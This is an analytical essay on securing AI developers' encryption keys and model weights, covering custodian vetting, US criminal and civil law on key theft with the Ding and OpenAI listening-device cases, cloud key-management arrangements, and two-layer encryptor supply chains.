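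Thiergart and colleagues call the scale the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that it is strong enough. The first open question in their draft is whether private vetting can suffice for SL5. They write that companies may need government involvement through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring California and Illinois would allow.

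Their doubt is justified, because the scale copies the parts of a clearance that depend on the candidate's honesty and on public records. A competent foreign service would prepare its recruit to pass both kinds of check.

### How much vetting can predict

Even with access to government files, vetting would miss many traitors. Because few people ever sell secrets, a screening test that errs only occasionally will still accuse far more honest people than guilty ones. In its 2003 review of the polygraph, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while he was selling secrets to Moscow. The ban on polygraphs probably weakens a private developer's vetting less than it seems to.

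Checks before hiring also cannot detect people who decide to turn against their employer after joining, and many do so years later. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure studied more than 100 insider cases and reported in 2013 that only about 6% involved someone who had joined in order to abuse their access. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, an analysis of what personnel security can teach about untrustworthy AI systems, concede that insider risk from humans remains hard to understand and manage after decades of effort.

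Imperfect vetting can still be worthwhile, because the two-person and quorum rules multiply its effect. Suppose one applicant in 100 works for an adversary, and vetting rejects half of such people and mistakenly rejects 10% of honest ones. Of 100 applicants, about ten honest people are turned away, and the share of adversary agents falls from 1% of applicants to about 0.56% of those who pass.

Under a 3-of-5 quorum, a thief needs three corrupt holders to use a root key. If the holders are independent of one another, vetting that roughly halves the risk from each person cuts the chance of theft from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 600,000. The benefit shrinks if one adversary can prepare several recruits to pass the same checks, since the holders are then no longer independent.

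The ten honest people bear much of the harm, and some honest people would be more likely than others to be wrongly refused. Someone with relatives in three countries gives an investigator more to worry about than someone whose family has never left Ohio. An appeal would help a little. A developer can also soften the consequences by treating a refusal as a decision about one post, so that the engineer keeps his job but does not hold keys.

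Vetting files are a security risk because a thief could learn from them who the custodians are and which debts, affairs or family worries might be used to pressure them. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. A developer should keep its vetting files off its ordinary network, perhaps with an outside firm. Once it has made a decision and the period for appeals and legal claims has passed, it should destroy the detailed answers and keep only a record of who passed, when, and under which conditions.

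Privacy objections also apply to monitoring after hiring, which may do more good than the first screening. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* distinguishes measures that an organisation takes before it trusts someone, such as vetting, from those it takes while the person holds that trust. Of the later measures, a duty to report foreign contacts may be the most useful for custodians. A custodian who must report every new foreign acquaintance can describe an odd approach without seeming to confess to anything. A company that punishes people for such reports will soon stop receiving them, so a custodian who reports promptly should normally keep the post.

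Closely monitoring what custodians do with keys intrudes little on their private lives, but monitoring their personal messages or movements outside work would intrude a great deal and reveal little about a careful person. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce recommends using personnel records, because ongoing conflicts with colleagues and signs of resentment often precede insider crime. It also warns that doing so raises significant privacy concerns, and suggests involving lawyers.

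### Former intelligence officers on the payroll

Developers have begun to build teams for this work. OpenAI had tightened its staff vetting by July 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Hiring then accelerated, according to Revelio Labs workforce data compiled by Reuters and reported in Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026). The 2026 figures run only to mid-November.

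| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

The figures count people the companies hired for counterintelligence work, some of whom are former spies. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that there are not enough experienced people to meet the demand.

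Former NSA director Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic appointed former CIA deputy director David Cohen and former NSA cybersecurity director Dave Luber to its national security advisory council. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), again from the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff.

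Recent events show why vetting is urgent. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned in a filing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that states might pressure staff after they joined.

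A private employer can detect a false identity without government files. A developer can require every custodian to appear in person with original documents, compare the documents and the person with the face seen in video interviews, and call former employers on numbers it finds itself. This takes a few hours per person. Pressure on existing staff is harder to see from outside. Former intelligence officers have an advantage in spotting it, because they have probably recruited a source or watched someone do it.

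The in-house teams' assessments also fall outside the ICRAA rules on reports from outside investigators, so the company has less reason to fear that a candidate will receive a copy. But nobody outside the company checks the teams' judgement, and an investigator who can open every custodian's file is also a target. Investigators should go through the same vetting as the people they investigate and hold no keys.

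Executives and directors need the same treatment if they hold cards in a quorum. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, warns that by the time a security officer raises concerns about a new relationship, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". The security team should therefore be able to suspend a director's card without his consent and tell the audit committee afterwards. Suspending one card in a 3-of-5 quorum leaves four, so a mistaken suspicion would not stop work.

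A developer might also look for custodians who have held a clearance. OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with one, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. A past clearance shows that the government once searched files closed to the company and found nothing disqualifying. But the company can't read the investigation, and eligibility usually lapses about two years after a person leaves cleared work. Since the government gives clearances only to citizens, a developer that required one when no contract did would in effect restore the citizenship rule. It can safely treat a past clearance as one favourable fact among several and still run its own checks.

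## Holding custodians to their duties without classification law

A custodian who passes every check can still sell a key years later. The government tries to deter this with sections 793, 794 and 798 of the federal criminal code, but none of them is likely to apply to the custodian of an AI developer's own keys.

### What a government custodian risks

Section 794 covers anyone who passes national defence information to a foreign government, intending or having reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help the other country. The maximum penalty is life in prison, or death in a few kinds of case, including those where the information directly concerns cryptography. Section 793 has a ten-year maximum and covers people who give defence information to anyone not entitled to it, lose it through gross negligence, or know of a loss and fail to report it promptly. Section 798 has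 the same maximum and deals specifically with codes and ciphers.

Judges have imposed severe sentences for selling keys. John Walker received life in prison, and Jerry Whitworth, the man he recruited, received 365 years.

Most custodians who break the rules never go to court. The agency can withdraw their clearance, which disqualifies them from their own job and any other that requires one. Service members are also subject to military law, under which neglecting a duty can bring up to three months' confinement, or six if the neglect was wilful, even if nobody obtained a key.

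### Why section 798 does not cover a company's key

Section 798 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully disclose four kinds of classified information: how a US or foreign government code or cipher system works or is used, the devices those governments use for encryption or for intercepting communications, their interception activities, and anything learned by intercepting a foreign government's communications. Information counts as classified only if a US government agency has specifically restricted its distribution for national security reasons.

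A developer's link key meets neither condition, because no agency has restricted it and it belongs to a company's cipher system. This is true even if the government uses the same model of encryptor or the developer stamps the key "SL5-protected".

Sections 793 and 794 leave slightly more room for argument, because they refer to information "relating to the national defense" rather than classified information. A prosecutor could argue that the keys to the most capable AI models qualify. But courts have generally asked whether the government itself kept the information closely held, and it has never had these keys. A developer would therefore be unwise to tell its custodians that they face an espionage charge.

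### Charges that could fit a stolen company key

Several other federal laws could apply, but each of them has a gap.

| Law | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | He knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years | Proof of the link to a government |
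| Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | He took a trade secret tied to a commercial product or service for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this would injure the owner | 10 years | A key may not be a trade secret |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | He used a computer without permission, or got into parts of it that were off limits to him | Usually 1 year, or 5 if for gain | A custodian has permission |
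| Wiretap law | He intercepted private communications, or helped someone who did | 5 years | He must have known about the tap |
| Export controls | He wilfully handed over a key, knowing that this would release controlled technology without a licence | 20 years | The data behind the key must need a licence |

The elements in the first row follow the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states. The maximum fine for an individual is $5 million for economic espionage and $250,000 for trade-secret theft.

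The export rules are the only ones in the table that explicitly cover keys. They class decryption keys and passwords as "access information", and sending a key abroad requires a licence if sending the technology it unlocks would. So prosecutors would not have to show that the key itself had any value. Their weakness is that the rules on AI technology keep changing. Controls on two Anthropic models were imposed and lifted within a few weeks in June 2026, so a custodian's guilt could depend on the month he sold the key.

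The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, which makes it harder to use against a custodian who steals keys. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database that he was entitled to use. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he never entered a part of the system that was closed to him. A custodian with the right to export keys is in much the same position when he exports one for a spy. The charge becomes much stronger if the developer has set its HSM to require two people for every export and the custodian gets round this with a colleague's card.

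### Whether a key is a trade secret

Federal law defines a trade secret as information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has independent economic value because others don't know it. The statute lists "codes" among its examples. A key easily meets the secrecy requirement, but whether it has independent economic value is debatable, since a random 256-bit number is worth nothing apart from the data it decrypts.

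Courts have disagreed about whether passwords can be trade secrets, in two cases that raise the same problem but did not involve encryption keys. In *State Analysis v. American Financial Services Association* (2009), a federal court in Virginia held that passwords to a database had no independent economic value. Two years later, in *PhoneDog v. Kravitz*, a federal court in San Francisco allowed a company to go ahead with a trade-secret claim over the password to a Twitter account.

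Prosecutors can partly avoid the question by charging an attempt or conspiracy to steal the research the key protects, which carries the same maximum penalty as the theft itself. They would then have to prove that the custodian intended someone to read the traffic. That is easy if he sold the key to people tapping the line, but much harder if investigators find a copy in his flat and no buyer.

If the key register records what each key protects, a custodian who signed for a key can hardly claim not to have known what he was selling. The register is also evidence that the developer took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. A developer that leaves keys unsecured could lose the legal protection it would need after a theft.

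### Fourteen convictions and less than a year in prison

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best available guide to how these laws work against an insider at an AI company. Ding joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government and founded a company in China that proposed to build similar technology.

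Prosecutors charged Ding with trade-secret theft in March 2024 and added economic espionage in February 2025. Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges on the grounds that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused because the statute doesn't require foreign government sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each crime.

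Chhabria later threw out all seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Ding dealt with people at Chinese technology companies, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* identifies the distance between those companies and the Chinese state as the deciding issue. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

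On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding for the seven thefts to one year minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

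Other thieves of trade secrets have fared worse. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company developing military sensors, pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. The files concerned technology for detecting missile launches, which probably made the harm easier to see.

A custodian who sold a key could benefit from the same arguments as Ding. A foreign intelligence service would probably buy through a private company, and the custodian might avoid asking who owned it. That would leave prosecutors with trade-secret theft, for which the sentence depends heavily on the owner's financial loss. The loss could be hard to prove, because the developer would still have its key and it might be impossible to show which recordings the buyer had decrypted. But Ding's sentence also reflects how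 little he did with what he took, and a court would presumably treat a professional operation more harshly.

### The recorder behind the television

The OpenAI listening device case is at an earlier stage, and no court has yet decided whether the accused is guilty. OpenAI staff found the device in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). About two days earlier, someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him.

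Prosecutors say that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there, and that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. They also say that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that his wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October on tickets bought by a Saudi military official (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and the arrest a surprise, and described Alfozan's own one-way ticket as "prepaid" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

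A magistrate judge kept him in custody on 19 October. He has since been released, and prosecutors want a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

The charge is a single count under the wiretap law, with a maximum of five years. The government describes the case as a matter of national security, but prosecutors have so far relied on a law that would apply equally to someone bugging a neighbour. This helps them because they don't have to prove that anyone said anything valuable in the room, or that a foreign government would have benefited. The nearest equivalent for a link key would be a charge of helping someone tap the line.

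### Carelessness without a theft

All the private-sector crimes in the table require knowledge or intent, so a custodian who leaves an HSM card in a taxi has committed none of them, even if a spy finds it. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client might have been a bad employee but "that is not a crime". The argument failed for Ding, who copied files on purpose, but it would be correct for a custodian who was only careless.

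| What the custodian does | Government custodian | Company custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Loses a key through gross negligence | Up to 10 years (section 793) | Dismissal, perhaps a civil suit |
| Knows of a loss and hides it | Up to 10 years (section 793) | Dismissal, perhaps a civil suit |
| Leaves a key unattended, and nothing happens | Loss of clearance; confinement if in the military | A warning or dismissal |

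The difference is smaller in practice than in the table, because prosecutors have rarely charged gross negligence under section 793. The government deals with nearly all careless custodians through retraining, reprimands and clearance decisions. The industrial security rules also require cleared contractors to keep a graduated scale of disciplinary measures, and any company can copy that scale.

### Lawsuits, money and dismissal

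A developer can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 without waiting for a prosecutor. It can recover its losses and whatever the thief gained, and the court can award up to twice that amount on top if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary cases a judge can order the seizure of property before the thief knows about the suit, which might recover a stolen disk before the thief leaves the country. Here too, a key may or may not count as a trade secret, so the developer should also have a contract that forbids copying or disclosing keys in either case.

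Damages are a poor remedy, however, because a custodian earning $250,000 a year could never repay the cost of a stolen research programme. A contract clause setting damages at $5 million for any lost key would probably fail in California, where the sum must be reasonably related to the loss the parties could have expected. California also prevents employers from docking pay for losses unless the employee was dishonest, wilful or grossly negligent.

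Unvested stock gives the company more leverage. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court upheld a plan under which an employee who left early forfeited unvested shares. A custodian with three years of vesting left has a lot to lose from a serious breach, and the company does not have to sue to cancel the shares.

Dismissal is the quickest penalty but much weaker than losing a clearance. A cleared employee's record follows him to every other cleared job, whereas a custodian dismissed by one AI developer can apply to another the next week, and many employers will confirm only his dates of employment. A list shared among developers of people dismissed for mishandling keys would probably fall under the laws on background checks.

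### What a custodian may not sign away

Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff sign access agreements before they get access, at least once a year after that, and whenever their sensitivity level changes, the company rescreens them or the terms change. The sensible terms for a custodian are mostly duties that the earlier controls depend on, such as never handling a key alone, reporting every suspected loss at once, and returning all credentials on leaving. Several other terms a security team might want would be unlawful.

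The company cannot stop a custodian from reporting suspected lawbreaking. Federal law protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer for that purpose. An employer that doesn't mention this protection in an employee's confidentiality agreement loses the right to extra damages and legal fees from that employee. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to obstruct reports to it. California protects employees who report suspected violations to the authorities or to a manager. Its 2025 law on frontier AI adds protection for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which arguably includes those who guard the keys to model weights.

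These protections do little to weaken a developer's security. A custodian who tells a regulator that the company has skipped key changes for six months has no reason to include a key. In the agreement, the developer could let custodians report anything about how it handles keys and ask them to leave out the keys themselves.

Silence can also hide security problems from the people who could fix them. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people who said staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security for years. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. In May 2024, the company dropped exit terms that threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity unless they promised not to criticise it.

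OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to tell discipline from retaliation. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers had accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Both accusations could be true, since someone with a genuine safety concern can also break rules on handling sensitive information.

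If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, California law presumes retaliation until the employer gives a lawful reason. If the employee then shows that the report contributed to the decision, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A developer that wants to be able to dismiss a careless custodian should therefore write down its penalties in advance, apply them equally whether or not someone has made a report, and have the audit committee review the dismissal of anyone who has.

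### Restrictions after a custodian leaves

The SL5 draft does not specify the post-employment restrictions that SenL-5 staff accept. The most obvious one, a non-compete clause, is unavailable in California. State law voids almost every contract that restrains someone from working in a lawful occupation, and in 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. Since 2024, California has also prohibited employers from putting a non-compete clause in an employment contract, and employees can sue over one wherever they signed it.

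A San Francisco developer therefore can't stop a custodian from joining a competitor, and probably can't stop him from joining a laboratory owned by a foreign state. Federal law bars some former intelligence employees from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave, with a possible prison sentence for violators, but a private contract can't replace that statute.

A lasting duty of confidentiality remains, covering such things as the network's layout and the names of the other custodians. A developer can also keep a departing custodian on the payroll for a few months without access, though the custodian is free to refuse and resign. Changing the keys whenever a custodian leaves protects the company more than these terms do.

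### How much punishment deters

Suppose a custodian plans to sell a key and leave the country, and expects ten years in prison if the police catch him first. If he puts the chance of that at 5%, his expected punishment is half a year. A 40-year sentence would raise his expected punishment to two years, while keeping the ten-year sentence and increasing the chance of arrest to 50% would raise it to five. People don't calculate this precisely, but the criminologist Daniel Nagin reached a similar conclusion in a 2013 review of deterrence research. He found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the likelihood of getting caught than that they respond to longer sentences.

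A long prison sentence is less likely to deter a custodian working for a foreign state. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia or Saudi Arabia, so a custodian who reaches one of them is probably safe. One whose parents have received threats may fear for them more than he fears prison. For these people, the rule at SenL-4 and above that staff must give notice of travel is more useful than adding ten years to the maximum sentence. If a custodian books a one-way flight without declaring it, the company has a reason to suspend his access that day.

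Heavy penalties still have two benefits that a private developer would lack. They may deter the accomplice whom the two-person rule forces a thief to recruit, and who may be unwilling to flee abroad. They also give prosecutors bargaining power. Walker pleaded guilty and told investigators what he had sold, partly to get a lighter sentence for his son, whom he had drawn into the ring. After a theft, the developer would need to know which keys were taken and when, and a thief facing one year in prison has less reason to tell it than one facing life.

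Severe penalties for carelessness can do harm by discouraging prompt reports. Suppose a custodian notices at nine in the evening that his HSM card is missing. If he expects to lose his job, he may search all night and report the loss at nine the next morning, which gives whoever has the card 12 hours to use it. If he knows that a prompt report will lead to nothing worse than a retraining session, he is more likely to call at once, and the company can cancel the card within minutes. The developer should promise leniency for mistakes that people report within an hour of noticing them, and reserve dismissal for people who hide them.

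## Keys within reach of cloud, data-centre and equipment suppliers

Vetting, access agreements and the threat of dismissal apply only to people who work for the developer. In the three-site network, 12 of these people have access to keys, but many others can affect those keys without signing for one. The engineers who write an encryptor's firmware work for its manufacturer. If one of the sites is in a rented hall, the landlord's technicians can walk past the racks at night. An outside network engineer with no access to keys may still be able to change which traffic an encryptor encrypts. A developer that uses a cloud company's key-management service also depends on that company's administrators.

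Government custodians' keys are less exposed to suppliers because the NSA produces many of those keys, approves the custodians' equipment and controls its delivery, while a private AI developer has to buy from suppliers that sell to the public.

### Four places to keep a key

Cloud services normally use two levels of key. When a customer stores a file, the storage service encrypts it under a new data key, and the key-management service encrypts that data key under a root key. The storage service can then store the encrypted data key with the file. Anyone who can use the root key can decrypt every data key under it.

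*Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), joint guidance from the NSA and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, describes a range of ways to divide control of keys between provider and customer. At one end, the provider creates and manages the keys, and the customer usually can't choose the algorithm. At the other, the customer encrypts everything before uploading it. The provider then can't read the data, but this approach is incompatible with nearly every cloud service, because most services have to read data to process it.

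The table compares four arrangements. In the first three, the developer's traffic ends at machines that the provider runs.

| Who holds the key | Who could read the traffic alone | Who could stop the service | What record the developer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The provider | The provider | Whatever the provider chooses to log |
| Customer, inside the provider's service | The provider, by misusing the service, or the customer's own key administrator | Either | The provider's log of each use of the key |
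| Customer, in its own HSM outside the provider | The provider, but only while its machines are working on the data | Either | Its own log of each request, which it can compare with the provider's |
| Developer, in encryptors that only it runs | Nobody outside, unless the equipment is flawed | The developer, or whoever owns the cable or supplies the power | Its own device logs |

The second arrangement is the usual one for sensitive data. According to AWS's *Key stores*, Amazon's standard key service generates customers' keys in HSMs validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, and the keys never leave them unencrypted, so an Amazon employee can't copy a usable key. But the provider also runs the software that passes requests to the HSM, and NSA & CISA warn that customers can expect only limited assurance when the provider controls all the cryptographic resources. The Microsoft signing key stolen in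 2023 was also under the provider's control, and customers could not protect it.

Cloud customers may also share an HSM. NSA & CISA distinguish shared devices, where only the provider's software separates customers, from partitioned ones, where one customer might still be able to read another's memory. A dedicated HSM removes both risks, but the customer needs staff who can run it properly. A cloud company may also rely on a second cloud company's key service without the customer knowing, so a developer should ask who operates the key service it is buying.

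Destruction is another weak point because a deleted key often waits in a pending state from which someone may be able to restore it, and providers frequently guarantee its final destruction only after several months. The developer's key register should therefore show a cloud key as destroyed on the provider's final date, not on the day someone clicked "delete". Key labels also need care because they often appear in logs that the provider can read. A dishonest administrator could use a label such as "training-testing link" to identify which key to go after.

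### The customer's own HSM outside the cloud

Amazon also lets customers keep a root key in an HSM on their own premises. According to AWS's *External key stores*, Amazon's service encrypts each data key with its own key, then sends the result to the customer's HSM to be encrypted again, so neither company can decrypt the stored data key alone. The service supports only symmetric keys, so a developer could not use it for a certificate authority's root key or a code-signing key.

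Every request identifies the caller and the key, and passes through a proxy program that the developer runs. This gives the developer a log that Amazon cannot edit, in addition to Amazon's own. Among cloud arrangements, this comes closest to the government's central office of record, because a request that appears in only one of the two logs needs an explanation. But the logs record nothing past the data key, so they do not show what happened to the data once a machine had decrypted it.

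The developer can also turn off the proxy, for example if an administrator at the provider comes under suspicion. New decryption requests then fail immediately. According to AWS, services that already hold a data key in memory keep working until the key expires from the cache, which takes a few minutes for some storage, or until the customer deactivates the resource. A server with an encrypted disk attached could therefore keep running for days, so the emergency plan has to include shutting such machines down.

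AWS advises most customers against this arrangement. If the proxy fails or responds too slowly, the customer may be unable to start servers or open databases. An AWS product manager compared it to "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". AWS would rather sell its standard service, but the warning is fair. If the external key is lost, the data is lost for good, so the key needs a backup under a quorum like any other root key. As a cheaper compromise, AWS suggests importing a key into the standard service with a very short expiry.

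Only the fourth arrangement fits the SL5 draft. A network with no outside connections can't call a public cloud service, so the developer has to run its own encryptors and HSMs. Most developers do not have such a network yet, so they choose among the first three.

### Rented machines that decrypt the data

Holding its own keys protects a developer less if another company owns the computers that use them. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's model weights are no more secure than its compute providers. It concludes that Anthropic probably falls short of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments, because it seems unlikely to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied in a note on the essay. The dispute depends partly on whether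 a cloud company's staff count as "insiders", since the policy excludes some insiders from the threats it covers.

The same limit applies to keys whenever the provider's machines decrypt the traffic. A cloud company has strong reasons not to spy on a large customer, because it would lose far more if caught than it could gain from the secrets. Those reasons should restrain the company's executives, but they are much less likely to restrain a single administrator whom a foreign service has recruited.

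Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that prevent their owner from reading the data they process. Data would reach the chip encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it only internally, where the host computer could not read it. Before releasing a key, the developer could require attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and firmware. Current commercial chips do not fully provide this protection. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host's main processor for part of it, and the commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attacks. Data-centre technicians have physical access, so for now the developer still needs to escort them, as the draft requires in Red Zones, and log what each visitor does.

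### Outside organisations that could defeat one layer

Suppose the developer in the three-site example rents the hall for its testing site and pays a contractor to maintain the outer encryptors.

| Outside organisation | What it controls | Layers it could defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the outer encryptors | Their firmware | Outer |
| Maker of the inner encryptors | Their firmware | Inner |
| Maker of an HSM | The firmware of the device that creates that layer's link keys | One, or both if it supplied both HSMs |
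| Maintenance contractor | The outer encryptors' settings | Outer |
| Reseller that delivers both sets of encryptors | The devices before the developer receives them | Possibly both |
| Landlord of the testing site | The building and its power | None if its staff have escorts, possibly both if they don't |
| Owner of the cable | The line outside the sites | None |

Thiergart and colleagues require the two encryptors to come from different suppliers, but not the HSMs. If one company made both HSMs, a flaw in how they generate random numbers could make every link key on the network guessable, regardless of who made the encryptors. The developer should buy its two HSMs from different makers and have each set of encryptors delivered separately.

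The owner of the cable can record when traffic flows and how much, even though they can't read it. A sudden rise in traffic between the training and testing sites might show that a new model is ready for testing. Some encryptors can hide this by sending a constant stream of data, which uses more bandwidth.

### What a second supplier adds

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a US manufacturer, reported finding unauthorised code in the firmware of some of its firewalls. The code could allow someone who had recorded a customer's encrypted traffic to decrypt it, and researchers traced the code back to 2012. A customer with perfect custody of its keys would still have been exposed for three years. A second encryptor from another maker, placed behind the first, would have kept the recorded traffic unreadable.

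The second layer also gives the developer time to repair a flaw in the first. When a maker discloses one, the link can run on the other layer during the repair instead of shutting down or running unprotected. Flaws in both layers help an attacker only if they expose the same traffic, so the developer should never update both layers in the same week.

Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious compromise over the life of the network. If the compromises are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 1 in 400. If there is also a 1% chance that something common to both, such as a shared component, fails and exposes them together, the total rises to about 1 in 80. Adding a third encryptor with the same component would hardly help, because the 1% risk would remain.

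Buying encryption from two companies doesn't guarantee two independent layers of protection. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and had it weaken many of them. Swiss journalists reported in 2020 that a second Swiss maker, Omnisec, had also sold weakened devices. A customer who bought one machine from each might have had both layers of encryption weakened.

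The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets government users protect classified information with two layers of commercial products. The NSA treats products from two manufacturers as independent. According to its *Components List*, one manufacturer can also supply both layers if their code bases differ significantly and it can document that the supply-chain risk is no greater than with two vendors. The NSA has approved some Cisco products for multi-site networks on this basis. A developer should ask the same questions about code and supply chain when it buys from two separate manufacturers, because their products may contain the same cryptographic library or processor.

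Both layers of encryption will probably use the same published algorithms, so a mathematical weakness would affect both. NSA and CISA advise planning a move to quantum-resistant algorithms, which matters more for a developer whose traffic recorded today will still be valuable in ten years.

The extra layer also makes each link less reliable. Encryptors should fail closed, so that a broken one blocks traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. Each link has four encryptors in series, and if each works 99.9% of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 18 hours with one layer. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to design backup devices for fail-closed encryptors.

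### When one person manages both layers

Using separate manufacturers, HSMs and custodians for the two layers of encryption doesn't help if the same administrator manages both sets of encryptors, because both layers then depend on one login. The administrator doesn't need a key to expose traffic, because an encryptor's settings determine which traffic it encrypts and which devices it accepts as partners. The same problem arises if one contractor maintains both layers, or if two administrators, even honest ones, manage their separate layers from the same workstation.

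Custody rules that cover only keys therefore leave a gap, much of which the developer can close by applying similar controls to encryptor settings. The key register holds a fingerprint of each encryptor's configuration, two people assigned to that encryptor's layer must approve any change, and the reviewer checks the device's settings against the register at every monthly key change. The inner layer should already have encrypted everything that reaches an outer encryptor, so a monitoring device between the two layers can provide an independent check by raising an alarm if it detects readable traffic. Whoever receives the alarm should manage neither layer.

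Two layers of encryption protect data only on the line between the sites. A researcher recruited by an adversary, or malicious software in the research office, can read the data before it reaches either encryptor.

### Government encryptors and commercial ones

The NSA certifies Type 1 encryptors, the strongest the government uses, for protecting classified information. Most are "controlled cryptographic items", which the government tracks by serial number from the factory to destruction, even though a device with no key in it is unclassified. Anyone tampering with one in transit would have to get past the same kind of accounting that protects keys.

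For FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation, an accredited laboratory checks a cryptographic module against a published standard. Level 3 requires the module to identify each operator individually and respond to attempts to open it. The laboratory doesn't investigate the manufacturer's staff or follow the device to the customer. The certificate applies only to particular firmware versions, so a customer who installs an urgent fix may have to run unvalidated firmware until the laboratory and the government have finished reviewing the new version. NSA and CISA note that the certificate also lists any exceptions to the overall level, so buyers should read it instead of relying on the brochure.

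General Dynamics Mission Systems makes Type 1 encryptors, so it has an interest in how they compare with layered commercial products. It contrasts the encryptors' "trusted supply chain" with the commercial supply chain behind layered products. It also says that layering increases cost and delay, and that the organisation using it has to register, configure and maintain the system and accept a share of the risk.

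Thiergart and colleagues call Type 1 a higher standard than Level 3 and say it may be preferable where the government cooperates. Developers generally need government work to get Type 1 equipment, so the draft sets Level 3 as the minimum. It lists whether Level 3 is enough against the adversary it describes as an open question.

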